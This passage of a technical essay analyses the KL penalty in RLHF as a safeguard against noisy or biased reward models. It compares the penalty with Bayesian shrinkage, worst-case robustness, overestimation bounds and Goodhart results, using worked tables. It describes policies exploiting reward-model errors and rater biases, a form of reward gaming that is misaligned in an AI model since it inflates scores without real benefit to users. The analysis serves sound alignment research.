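| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected true reward, raw scores | Expected true reward, shrunken scores |
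|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| 5 | 42.6% | 31.6% | 0.738 | 0.757 |
| 1 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 0.690 | 0.855 |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.627 | 0.972 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.600 | 1.200 |

The probabilities in the table are for the raw scores. With these scores, the best β improves on the reference policy by only about 0.004, and at β = 1 and below, training makes the policy worse than not training. The scores contain enough information to raise the expected true reward from 0.733 to 1.2, but the designer has to discount A's score separately to use it. If she only tuned β, however carefully, she would end up with almost no training and might wrongly conclude that the scores were useless.

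The result changes if the noisy output is also rare. Suppose the reference probabilities are 1% for A, 50% for B and 49% for C. A's score is 1.5 higher than B's, but B is 50 times as likely, so the tilted policy gives A more probability than B only if 1.5/β exceeds ln 50, or 3.91. For any β above about 0.38, the tilted policy favours B, as shrinkage does. At β = 0.5, its expected true reward is 0.97, up from 0.80 under the reference policy.

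If A and B swap reference probabilities, the penalty makes the problem worse. The tilted policy at β = 1 then gives A a probability of 92%, compared with 77% when all three outputs were equally likely, even though A's score is just as noisy as before. The penalty therefore corrects for noise only where outputs that are rarer under the reference policy also have noisier scores.

The penalty matches shrinkage exactly only if −β ln π_ref(y) equals, up to a constant, the amount by which shrinkage lowers each score. It isn't enough for noisier outputs to be rarer. Shrinkage lowers the scores by 2.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so at β = 0.5, B would have to be 67 times as likely as A under π_ref, and C 1.5 times as likely as B. These amounts also depend on the scores. If A had scored −3, shrinkage would have raised its score to −0.6, but the penalty would still have lowered it because A is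 rare.

One reason to expect the penalty and Bayesian shrinkage to have somewhat similar effects is that a reward model usually has less training data about rare outputs. In the kind of failure Bastani and colleagues describe, the optimiser exploits errors where data are sparse. But a reward model can also learn its raters' bias, such as a preference for long answers, from thousands of common examples.

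Separate shrinkage needs an estimate of the noise in each score. Mudd and colleagues have one because each of their product experiments comes with its own standard error. Like them, a designer could estimate the prior variance from past cases, using a sample of outputs that she has evaluated carefully. The noise is harder to estimate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard reward model returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty. The designer could train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, but with only five models the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, and the disagreement would not reveal an error that all five share.

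Hahami and colleagues also show what happens if someone adds reward uncertainty to the optimality reading of the penalty. They keep the reference policy as the prior over outputs and give each output its own distribution of possible rewards. They then average the probability of the optimality event, exp(r/β), over that distribution. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance s², the result is the same as replacing the score with

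μ + s²/(2β).

So uncertainty raises the effective reward, which is the opposite of what the designer wants. In the three-output example, the posterior variance is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The effective rewards are 0.6 + 0.4/β for A and 1.2 + 0.1/β for B, so A's is higher whenever β is below 0.5, even though the calculation uses the correct posterior for each reward. The exponential counts the chance that A is excellent so heavily that it outweighs A's lower average, much as conditioning on optimality favoured the lucky gamble. A Bayesian reading of the policy doesn't produce shrinkage, even with a prior over rewards added.

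### Do log-probabilities measure value?

When scores are equally noisy, the remaining argument for the penalty as a correction requires α to be positive, meaning that texts with higher log-probabilities are better on average before anyone looks at their scores.

One argument for this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. Its maximum-entropy version assumes that an expert chooses each output with probability proportional to exp(value/α), so better outputs are more common but mistakes still happen. Taking logs gives value = α ln(probability) + constant, which is the prior mean above. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) uses this framework to turn a language model's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) into a reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a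 related proof that an ordinary language model's raw outputs for each possible next token encode that token's value. The proof assumes the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations.

Web text fits that assumption poorly. People repeat clichés because they come easily to mind, and a popular misconception can be more common than the truth. A reference policy trained on careful experts' answers fits it better, though even experts may have different goals from the designer.

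The relationship between probability and quality is also nonlinear. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls. One of those studies puts the turning point near the average unpredictability of human writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that human writing isn't at the most probable end of a model's distribution, although text sampled to be improbable is often defective. A prior that fits these findings would have a positive α for gibberish and a negative α for the blandest text, which no single β can match.

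The KL penalty handles this better than searching for the mode does. It rewards likely text, but it also rewards spreading probability over many texts, and the two effects balance when the trained policy matches the reference policy. Samples from a good reference policy are about as predictable as the human text it learned from, so a strong penalty pulls the trained policy toward ordinary writing rather than the most probable string. This advantage, like the prevention of collapse, has nothing to do with noise in the rewards.

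Two papers test the link between log-probability and preference directly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, took pairs of answers from existing preference datasets and checked how often a model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, did the same for eight models from the Qwen2.5 family, using only the average per token. Guessing would give 50% on every dataset in the table, which shows the range across models:

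| Preference data | Whole-text log-probability | Average per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit answers ranked by votes, test set | 23–25% | 41–45% | Chen and colleagues |
| AlpacaFarm, with several human ratings per pair | 39–42% | 50–56% | Chen and colleagues |
| Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, test set | 46–47% | 50–53% | Chen and colleagues |
| Synthetic instruction-following pairs | 66–80% | 57–95% | Chen and colleagues |
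| RewardBench, a test set for reward models | Not reported | 61–77% | Li |

The KL penalty uses the log-probability of the whole text. On three of the four datasets where this was measured, the preferred answer has the higher log-probability less than half the time, which taken at face value would make α negative. Much of this is due to length, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text and preferred answers are usually longer. Raters may value the extra detail or they may overrate length, and we can't tell which from the percentages. The percentages also compare individual wordings, so they don't show that a KL penalty would make a policy write shorter answers overall, since the trained policy can still write long answers if the reference policy often does.

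Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length, and the results then range from below chance to nearly perfect. If the gaps in quality and in log-probability were normally distributed, 53% agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.09, and 77% to about 0.75. Chen and colleagues examined individual pairs that one model ranked correctly from the start and found that the preferred answer was usually unambiguously better. This suggests that log-probabilities can identify clearly bad answers but are much less useful for comparing two reasonable ones. During optimisation, a policy soon stops producing clearly bad answers unless the reward model overrates them.

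In Li's results, agreement rose with model size, from 61% for the smallest base model to 73% for the largest. Training on instructions raised the largest model's figure to 77%. Agreement was high for code and lower for adversarial questions, refusals and safety. Li warns that a response can be likely because of its style, length or formatting without being more useful, safer or more correct. So α appears to depend on both the model and the task, and a value estimated on code could be badly wrong for refusals.

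Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.38 between log-probability under a base model and the score from a reward model, in 50,000 texts written by a version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback. Between averages over large collections of texts, they found a correlation of −0.93. This negative correlation follows from the formula for the tilted policy, so it isn't evidence that unlikely texts are better. The log-probability of a text under the tilted policy is ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β minus a constant. The average of this quantity barely varies between large samples from that policy, so when the average of one of the two terms is higher, the average of the other has to be lower. Tan and colleagues stress that this happens whatever the relationship is for single texts. Only the 0.38 is evidence about α, and it compares log-probability with a reward model's score, not with true quality.

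That distinction matters because a reward model may overrate familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to the human raters who provide the training data. They model the reward as true usefulness plus a multiple of ln π_ref(y), plus noise. To test the model, they compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher log-probability per token tended to be rated more helpful, and the estimated multiple was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

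If this preference is a bias, the penalty counts familiarity twice. Let a be the size of the bias. The tilted policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose two jokes are equally good and one is twice as likely under the reference policy. With a = β, the trained policy tells the likelier joke four times as often, although the designer only asked it to stay close to a ratio of two. We can't use the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 directly in this formula, because they apply to the average per token and the formula uses the whole text. But the direction of the effect is the same for any positive a.

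Bias and value call for opposite corrections. Suppose likely texts really are better, with slope α, and the reward model also overrates them, with slope a. The analyst should first subtract a · ln π_ref(y) from each score and then shrink the result. The output with the highest posterior mean is now the mode of the tilted policy at

β = ασ²/τ² − a.

If α and a are equal, β should be positive only when the noise variance exceeds the prior variance. If the noise variance is smaller, the best β is negative, which would favour unlikely texts.

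The data in *Verbalized Sampling* can't separate α from a. The paper measures true usefulness by correctness, so it counts everything else that raters like about familiar text as bias. But if two answers are equally correct, the clearer one is more helpful, and clear writing is often more predictable, so part of the measured effect is probably real value. AI judges may have the same problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that their apparent preference for their own writing is really a preference for text they find easy to predict. When such a judge supplies the reward, an answer can score well because it is predictable, and a KL penalty toward a similar model then favours it further for the same reason.

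## What justifies the penalty when the reward itself is uncertain?

Likely texts are not reliably better, so the match with shrinkage only weakly supports the penalty. Another approach is to treat each output's true reward as uncertain and work out how a designer should respond. The Bayesian reading of the tilted policy gives the wrong answer here, though it seems the natural place to begin.

### Averaging over an uncertain reward

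As already noted, that reading raises an output's effective reward when the designer is uncertain about it. To see why, let p be her distribution over the reward. Hahami and colleagues average the optimality probability exp(r/β) over p, and the single score r̃ that would give the same probability satisfies

exp(r̃/β) = E_p[exp(r/β)], so r̃ = β ln E_p[exp(r/β)].

The exponential function curves upward, so its average is at least the exponential of the average, and r̃ is never below the mean of p. If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², the expectation is exp(μ/β + s²/2β²), which gives the formula from the previous section:

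r̃ = μ + s²/(2β).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers. One is known to be worth 1. The other's reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it has only a 2.3% chance of being the better answer. Its effective reward is nevertheless 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, and the tilted policy gives it 12 times the probability of the answer worth 1. Using the two means instead would make the answer worth 1 about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

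*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, by O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, argues that the usual version of control as inference ignores uncertainty because it puts expected rewards into the exponential. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the rest give slightly less than 1. An agent that will act many times should try the unknown action once, since it loses at most 3 and may gain 1 on every later turn. But the unknown action has an expected reward of 0, so with ten known actions and β = 0.5, the usual version chooses it only 1.3% of the time, although it has a 50% chance of being the best action. The "posterior" over actions is therefore not the probability that each action is optimal.

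Their remedy, K-learning, averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs, as Hahami and colleagues do. In the example, this raises the probability of the unknown action to 27%. In general, it adds a bonus of σ²/(2βn) to an action the agent has tried n times, where σ is a constant. This is the bonus s²/(2β) with s² = σ²/n. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' example, the best possible strategy had a total regret of 1.5 on average, and K-learning had at most 2.2. The regret of the usual version grew at least in proportion to the number of actions.

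Like the bonus in *EUBRL*, this makes sense only for an agent that learns from its trials. A designer with a fixed reward model who wants the highest expected true reward should use μ with no bonus or penalty.

### Worst-case rewards

To get a penalty for uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues replace Bayesian averaging with robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst plausible case. An imaginary adversary swaps the designer's beliefs p for a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

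min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal, the adversary's best move is to shift the whole distribution down by some distance d. The KL divergence is then d²/(2s²), and the total is μ − d + βd²/(2s²). This is lowest at d = s²/β, where it equals

μ − s²/(2β).

The optimistic bonus has become a penalty of the same size.

Developers who train several reward models already have rules for combining their scores, and the worst-case formula connects three of these rules. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an output a score of 2 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the sample variance is 0.71.

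| β | Optimistic reward | Worst-case reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.16 | −1.96 |
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | No lower limit |

With a very large β, the worst-case reward is the mean of the scores, and with β near 0 it is the lowest score. In between, the normal approximation gives the rule that subtracts 1/(2β) times the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues recommend this approximation for small ensembles, which have too few scores to estimate more than a mean and a variance. They also point out that it fails when β is small. At β = 0.1 it gives −1.96, although no model scored the output below 0.

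The formula determines how strongly to penalise variance only because it uses β for two quantities. In the training objective, β limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. In the adversary's problem, it represents distrust of the reward estimates. Hahami and colleagues say that the two values need not be equal and that they set them equal for simplicity. The awkward result is that a designer who raises β from 0.1 to 0.4 because her rewards are noisy also cuts the variance penalty to a quarter of its size.

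Worst-case scoring also differs from shrinkage. Suppose β = 0.5 and two outputs have rewards that have already been shrunk, the first with a posterior mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.8, the second with a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.2. Their worst-case rewards are 0.7 and 1.0, so the second output ranks higher, although its expected reward is 0.3 lower. A designer might accept that loss if she is averse to risk or suspects that her variances are too low. Worst-case scoring corrects individual scores before the KL penalty applies, and it requires a variance for each output. The ordinary penalty uses no variances and needs a separate justification.

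### The penalty as an adversary

Two such justifications rest on a single inequality. Rewriting the objective J earlier showed that it can't exceed β ln Z, whatever the scores are. For any function g of the outputs, this means that

E_π[g] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β ln E_ref[exp(g/β)],

where E_π and E_ref are averages over outputs of the trained policy and the reference policy. The inequality, known as the Donsker–Varadhan bound, limits how far the average of g can rise when the policy changes.

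Now let g be the amount Δ(y) by which an adversary lowers the reward of each output, and restrict the adversary to choices that satisfy

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

The right-hand side of the inequality is then at most zero, so the adversary can lower the policy's average reward by at most β · KL(π‖π_ref). Choosing Δ(y) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] achieves exactly that reduction and uses the whole budget. The penalised objective therefore equals the average reward after the largest reduction the adversary can make. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a general version of this duality in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, and Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derived the budget and the worst case for the KL divergence in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*.

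In the first two-output example, A had a reward of 1 and B had a reward of 0, and the best policy at β = 1 raised the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.731. Against that policy, the adversary lowers A's reward by ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and raises B's by 0.62. Both outputs then have a reward of 0.62, which is also the maximum of J. The adversary has to raise B's reward because the budget is an average, so lowering one reward requires raising another.

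The useful guarantee is that, for any change to the reward within the budget, the policy's average reward after the change is at least J(π). Husain and colleagues found it striking that the penalised policy is always optimal for the worst-case reward. But with a single choice and a KL penalty, every policy is optimal for that reward because, as Brekelmans and colleagues note, it is the same for every output.

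How useful this guarantee is depends on whether real reward errors fit the budget. Because a cut for one output requires an increase for another, a reward model that overrates some outputs and underrates none always exceeds the budget. In the earlier example, the model overrated C by 2 and scored A and B correctly, so at β = 1 the budget sum is 0.95 + 0.05e², or 1.32. The guarantee still holds if we subtract β ln 1.32 = 0.28 from it. The average true reward is then guaranteed to be at least 0.56 − 0.28 = 0.28, and the policy achieves 0.39.

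The budget also assumes that reward errors can be larger for outputs that are less likely under the reference policy. The adversary can lower the reward of an output y by at most β ln(1/π_ref(y)), even if it raises all other rewards without limit. That is 0.69β for an output with a probability of one half and 6.9β for one with a probability of one in a thousand. The budget therefore allows a larger error for a carefully checked but unusual proof than for a familiar kind of answer that raters consistently overrate.

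The duality theorem of Husain and colleagues covers any convex penalty, not just the KL divergence, so every such penalty protects against some adversary. Penalties that lead to the same policy can also protect against different adversaries. For example, a bonus for randomness and a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy lead to the same behaviour because they differ only by a constant, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that they imply different sets of protected rewards. For the bonus, an earlier analysis had even suggested that this set excludes the unchanged training reward. To justify a KL penalty this way, a designer has to argue that her reward model's errors resemble the changes the KL adversary can make to the reward.

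Husain and colleagues ran two small tests with an algorithm that rewards randomness, which amounts to a penalty toward a uniform reference policy. When training an agent to swing a pendulum upright, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or below. When training a simulated robot to run, they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or below. In both tasks, a moderate penalty gave higher true rewards than no penalty, but strengths of 1 for the pendulum and 2.5 for the robot hurt performance. Randomness also helps an agent explore, so without a comparison run on the true reward, we can't tell how much of the gain came from robustness.

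Preparing for the worst case can also make a policy so cautious that it earns less true reward than standard training would achieve. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models against one reward model and evaluated them with another that stood in for the true reward. Two standard training algorithms reached peak true rewards of 1.20 and 1.27, while a method that maximised the worst-case reward reached only 0.79. Another method minimised the worst-case regret, meaning the gap between the policy and the best policy under the same altered reward, and reached 1.43. If all rewards are lower than they seem, the worst-case value falls but the regret doesn't, because no other policy would have done better. The adversary in this experiment could change rewards by a fixed total amount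 regardless of the reference probabilities, so the results do not directly test the KL adversary.

### A limit on overestimation

The same inequality gives a more direct argument if g is the reward model's actual error. Let b(y) = r(y) − R(y), and suppose that its average under the reference policy is zero, since a constant error doesn't affect the choice of policy. The errors are σ-sub-Gaussian under the reference policy if

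E_ref[exp(tb)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t.

Normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ satisfy this bound with equality. The definition also allows other distributions whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution's. For example, zero-mean errors that always lie between −1 and 1 satisfy it with σ = 1. Here σ describes how errors vary across the reference policy's outputs, not how uncertain the score of a single output is.

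Setting g = b and t = 1/β turns the right-hand side of the inequality into β · σ²/(2β²), so

E_π[b] ≤ β · KL(π‖π_ref) + σ²/(2β).

The left-hand side is the average overestimate of the trained policy's reward. The bound holds for every positive β, including values that had no role in training, so we can choose the one that makes it tightest. That is β = σ/√(2KL), at which the two terms are equal and

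E_π[b] ≤ σ√(2KL).

With σ = 1, the average overestimate is at most 1 at a KL divergence of 0.5, 2 at a divergence of 2, and 4 at a divergence of 8.

Subtracting the first form of the bound from the average proxy reward gives

E_π[R] ≥ J(π) − σ²/(2β).

The last term is the same for all policies, so maximising the ordinary penalised objective maximises a lower bound on the true reward. The argument doesn't require a prior over rewards or a variance for each output, and it applies to persistent errors. It is the most convincing justification considered so far for the penalty as developers use it.

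The bound can be far above the actual overestimate. Suppose that under the reference policy, true rewards and errors are independent and normal, each with variance 1. Training to the optimum at β = 0.5 raises the average score by 4, at a KL divergence of 4. Half of that gain, 2, is overestimation. The bound allows for an overestimate of up to 2.83, so it guarantees a real gain of only 1.17.

The bound also applies to any other quantity that is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, including the true reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses it to show that the average score can rise by at most σ√(2KL), whatever the training algorithm, where σ now describes the spread of the scores. A small KL divergence therefore limits real improvement as well as false improvement. The designer can be sure of a real gain only when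 the score rises by more than the limit on the error, which requires the errors to vary less than the scores.

The bound depends on σ, which is hard to measure. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one output, which it overrates by 10 and which the reference policy produces once in a million samples. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.01, but σ has to be at least 10/√(2 ln 1,000,000), or 1.9, to satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition. That is 190 times as large. A check of 10,000 samples would have a 1% chance of finding the faulty score. Mroueh notes that the usual construction of reward models puts no upper limit on their scores, so we can't assume that the scores are bounded. For tails somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian, Mroueh's version of the bound adds a term proportional to the KL divergence, and with sufficiently heavy tails there is no useful bound of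 this kind.

### Selection bias

A closely related result concerns analysts who try many analyses and report the most interesting one. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, let φ₁, …, φₘ be unbiased estimates with σ-sub-Gaussian noise and let T be the estimate that the analyst reports. They proved that the average bias of the reported estimate is at most

σ√(2I),

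where I is the mutual information between T and the estimates, a measure of how much the choice depends on the noise. If the analyst picks the largest of ten equally good options, I is ln 10 and the bound is 2.15σ, compared with the actual bias of 1.54σ. If she decides in advance which estimate to report, I is zero and so is the bias.

Mutual information is itself an average KL divergence. Imagine training a new reward model many times on fresh human judgements and training a policy on each one. If the reference policy stays fixed, then

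average KL(π‖π_ref) = I + KL(π̄‖π_ref),

where π̄ is the average of the trained policies. The first term measures how much the policy changes with the noise in the judgements. The second measures how far training moves the policy regardless of the noise. Only the first causes selection bias in Russo and Zou's sense, but the KL penalty charges the same price for both.

If one of a thousand options is so much better than the rest that the analyst always picks it, then I is zero and her estimate is unbiased. Her policy's KL divergence from a uniform reference policy is still ln 1000, or 6.9, and the bound based on that divergence would allow a bias of up to 3.7σ. A KL penalty would pull her away from the best option, while a penalty on I would not affect her choice.

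This version of the bound replaces the condition on errors across outputs with a condition on repeated training. The error in each output's score must average to zero when the reward model is retrained on fresh sets of judgements, and the reference policy can't depend on those judgements. If raters always prefer long answers, every new reward model will share the resulting error, and the bound doesn't cover it.

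Russo and Zou also suggest choosing at random with exponential weights, which is the tilted policy for a uniform reference. They compared this method with taking the highest estimates in a simulation that selected 100 of 101,000 candidates, 1,000 of which had real effects. The random method had less bias whether the real effects were strong or medium-sized. Both methods found real effects when these were strong, but the random method picked fewer when they were medium-sized, so part of its reduction in bias there came from making worse choices.

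### Learning from logged decisions

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory gives bounds that hold with high probability for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. Researchers apply it to off-policy learning, which improves a decision system, such as a recommender, using records of an older version's decisions and their results. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that the theory suits this problem because the older system can supply the prior P and the new one the posterior Q. Both are distributions over decision rules, and drawing a rule at random from Q and following it gives a policy π_Q.

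For n records, *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) gives the bound

cost(π_Q) ≤ estimated cost(π_Q) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(λn),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The number λ controls how strongly the estimate dampens extreme values. Minimising the right-hand side is KL-penalised training with a penalty strength of 1/(λn). For example, with λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05, a KL divergence of 7 and 10,000 records, the margin for error is (7 + 3)/100 = 0.1, and ten times as many records would reduce it to 0.01.

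The penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, where its reward can be estimated more reliably. To estimate how well a new policy would have done, the company gives more weight to old decisions that the new policy would make more often. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) explains that these estimates become more variable as the new policy moves away from the old one. The paper's bounds can be optimised directly to find a policy that improves on the old one with confidence. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) reports significant improvements over existing methods from keeping close to the old policy. It also notes that its own bound suggests a penalty on divergence while an earlier one suggests a penalty on variance, so the choice of penalty depends partly on which bound is used.

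Training on a reward model differs from learning from logged decisions in two ways. The policy's outputs are new, so there are no old decisions to reweight, and the scores are predictions rather than recorded results. Scoring more outputs doesn't reduce the reward model's persistent error, so if the PAC-Bayes formula were used here, n would have to count the human judgements behind the reward model, not the outputs it scores. The KL divergence in the formula is also at least as large as the KL divergence between the policies' outputs, so a small penalty term in ordinary training doesn't guarantee a small KL term in the bound.

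Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, treat the two kinds of error separately. Their sampling error shrinks as the number of prompts and outputs grows. For the reward model's own error, they assume that its training data came from the reference policy and show that

|E_π[b]| ≤ C · (root-mean-square error under π_ref), where C² = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²],

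if the prompts are the same in training and use. This bound has no sub-Gaussian condition and uses an ordinary average error, although Tang and colleagues point out that even this average is hard to observe from pairwise preferences. C measures coverage, meaning how well the reward model's training data represent the outputs that the new policy produces. The KL divergence sets a lower limit on C, which is at least exp(KL/2), but no upper limit, so a moderate KL penalty can leave C very large. For a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million output from the earlier example, C is 1,000. Multiplied by the root-mean-square error of 0.01, that gives 10, which is exactly the amount by which the reward model overrates the output.

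## How strong should the penalty be as reward noise grows?

The bounds on overestimation hold at any β, so the designer still has to choose β. To see how noise should affect her choice, we can use a model that gives the true reward exactly.

### Normal rewards and normal errors

Suppose the true reward R and the persistent error b of the reference policy's outputs are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variances τ² and σ². The proxy reward is r = R + b, so the tilted policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(R/β) · exp(b/β), up to a constant. Because R and b are independent, the first factor changes only the distribution of true rewards and the second changes only the distribution of errors.

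Multiplying a normal density with variance v by exp(x/β) gives

exp(−x²/2v + x/β) ∝ exp(−(x − v/β)²/2v),

which is the same bell curve shifted up by v/β. The mean true reward therefore rises from 0 to τ²/β, the mean error rises to σ²/β, and the mean proxy reward is their sum, (τ² + σ²)/β. The log ratio of the two policies is r/β − ln Z, where ln Z = (τ² + σ²)/(2β²). Its average is the KL divergence:

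KL = (τ² + σ²)/β² − (τ² + σ²)/(2β²) = (τ² + σ²)/(2β²).

With τ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| β | True reward, any σ | Proxy reward, σ = 0 | KL, σ = 0 | Proxy reward, σ = 1 | KL, σ = 1 | Proxy reward, σ = 2 | KL, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 40 |

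In this model, noise alone is no reason to use a penalty, because the true reward keeps rising as β falls, however noisy the scores are. At a given β, noise raises the proxy reward and the KL divergence but doesn't change the true reward. With σ = 2, four fifths of the gain in proxy reward is overestimation, yet halving β from 1 to 0.5 still doubles the gain in true reward.

This happens because shrinking every score by the same factor λ leaves their order unchanged. A higher score always means a higher expected true reward, but the expected increase is smaller than the increase in score.

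The result depends on how errors relate to true rewards. For any distribution, as 1/β increases, the mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and score under the current tilted policy. Here that covariance is always τ². If errors and true rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, it is τ² + ρτσ. With τ = 1, σ = 2 and ρ = −0.6, it is −0.2, so any training on the score lowers the true reward. Because this covariance doesn't change with β, the best penalty in the jointly normal model is either zero or infinite. An intermediate β gives the highest true reward only if the covariance starts positive and turns negative as the policy moves away from the reference, as it did in the earlier three-output example, where the top-scoring output was worthless.

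*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version of the result. It assumes that true rewards and errors are independent and light-tailed, that true rewards have no upper limit, and that scores have a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the mean true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are standard normal. Outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other outputs have accurate scores. Very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre outputs with unreliable scores. The tilted policy's mean true reward is 0.46 at β = 1 and 0.72 at β = 0.25, compared with 1 and 4 if every score were accurate. This mean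 approaches 1 as β approaches zero. For a policy that keeps only outputs above a score threshold, Kwa and colleagues say the mean true reward approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it also approaches 1. They suggest that dependence between errors and true rewards explains why true reward eventually falls in some experiments with learned reward models.

A real policy also has finitely many outputs, so the formulas fail when β is very small. If the reference policy gives equal probability to a million outputs, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, but the table lists 16 for β = 0.25 and σ = 1. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches always choosing the highest-scoring output. When σ = 1, that output's score averages 6.9, and half of that is true reward. The designer still does best without a penalty, but her average gain is limited to about 3.4.

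### When leaving the reference policy has a real cost

Now suppose that the designer has a separate reason to stay close to the reference policy, so that each unit of KL divergence costs her β₀ in true reward. She wants to maximise

E[R] − β₀ · KL = τ²/β − β₀(τ² + σ²)/(2β²).

Setting the derivative with respect to 1/β to zero gives

β = β₀(1 + σ²/τ²) = β₀/λ.

This is the penalty strength that matches shrinkage when all scores are equally noisy. It grows with the noise variance, so doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the amount added to β₀. With τ = 1 and β₀ = 0.5, the results are:

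| Noise variance | Best β | KL | True reward | Value after the cost | Value if β stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −3 |

Noise makes the policy move further from the reference for the same gain in true reward. If the designer ignores the noise and keeps β at β₀, the gain in true reward minus the KL penalty is (τ² − σ²)/(2β₀). Training therefore does more harm than good once the errors vary more than the true rewards.

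She can apply the formula without estimating σ² and τ² separately. If she carefully evaluates a sample of the reference policy's outputs and regresses these evaluations on the proxy scores, the slope is an estimate of λ. If λ is 0.5 and her evaluations are exact, a hundred outputs give a standard error of 0.05, so the slope will probably lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and β between 1.7β₀ and 2.5β₀. Dividing β₀ by the slope is also correct when errors and true rewards are correlated, provided they are jointly normal. If the slope is zero or negative, she shouldn't train on the reward.

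The weakness of this method is that it extrapolates. The trained policy's mean score is √(2KL) standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, which is 4 standard deviations at a divergence of 8. The highest of a hundred sampled scores averages only 2.5 standard deviations above the reference mean, so the sample provides little information about the outputs the trained policy will produce.

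The appropriate value of β also depends on the units of the reward. *IncentRL* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so how strong a penalty β = 1 imposes depends on the reward's scale. Some training algorithms divide scores by their standard deviation, which happens to correct for part of the noise. If the noise variance is three times the variance of the true rewards, the noise doubles the standard deviation of the scores, and dividing by it has the same effect as doubling β. The formula requires a β four times as large, so the designer still has to double it.

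β₀ is harder to estimate than λ, and for some tasks it may be close to zero. *AGPO* (2026) reports results for a mathematical language model trained with β set to 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. On all five tests, the model's single-attempt score was highest with β = 0 and 0.9 to 1.6 points lower with β = 0.001. These differences are small, and performance without a penalty declined noticeably when training ran for hundreds of steps. Still, the results fit a task where correctness is nearly all that matters and a program can check it.

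### Fixing the distance instead

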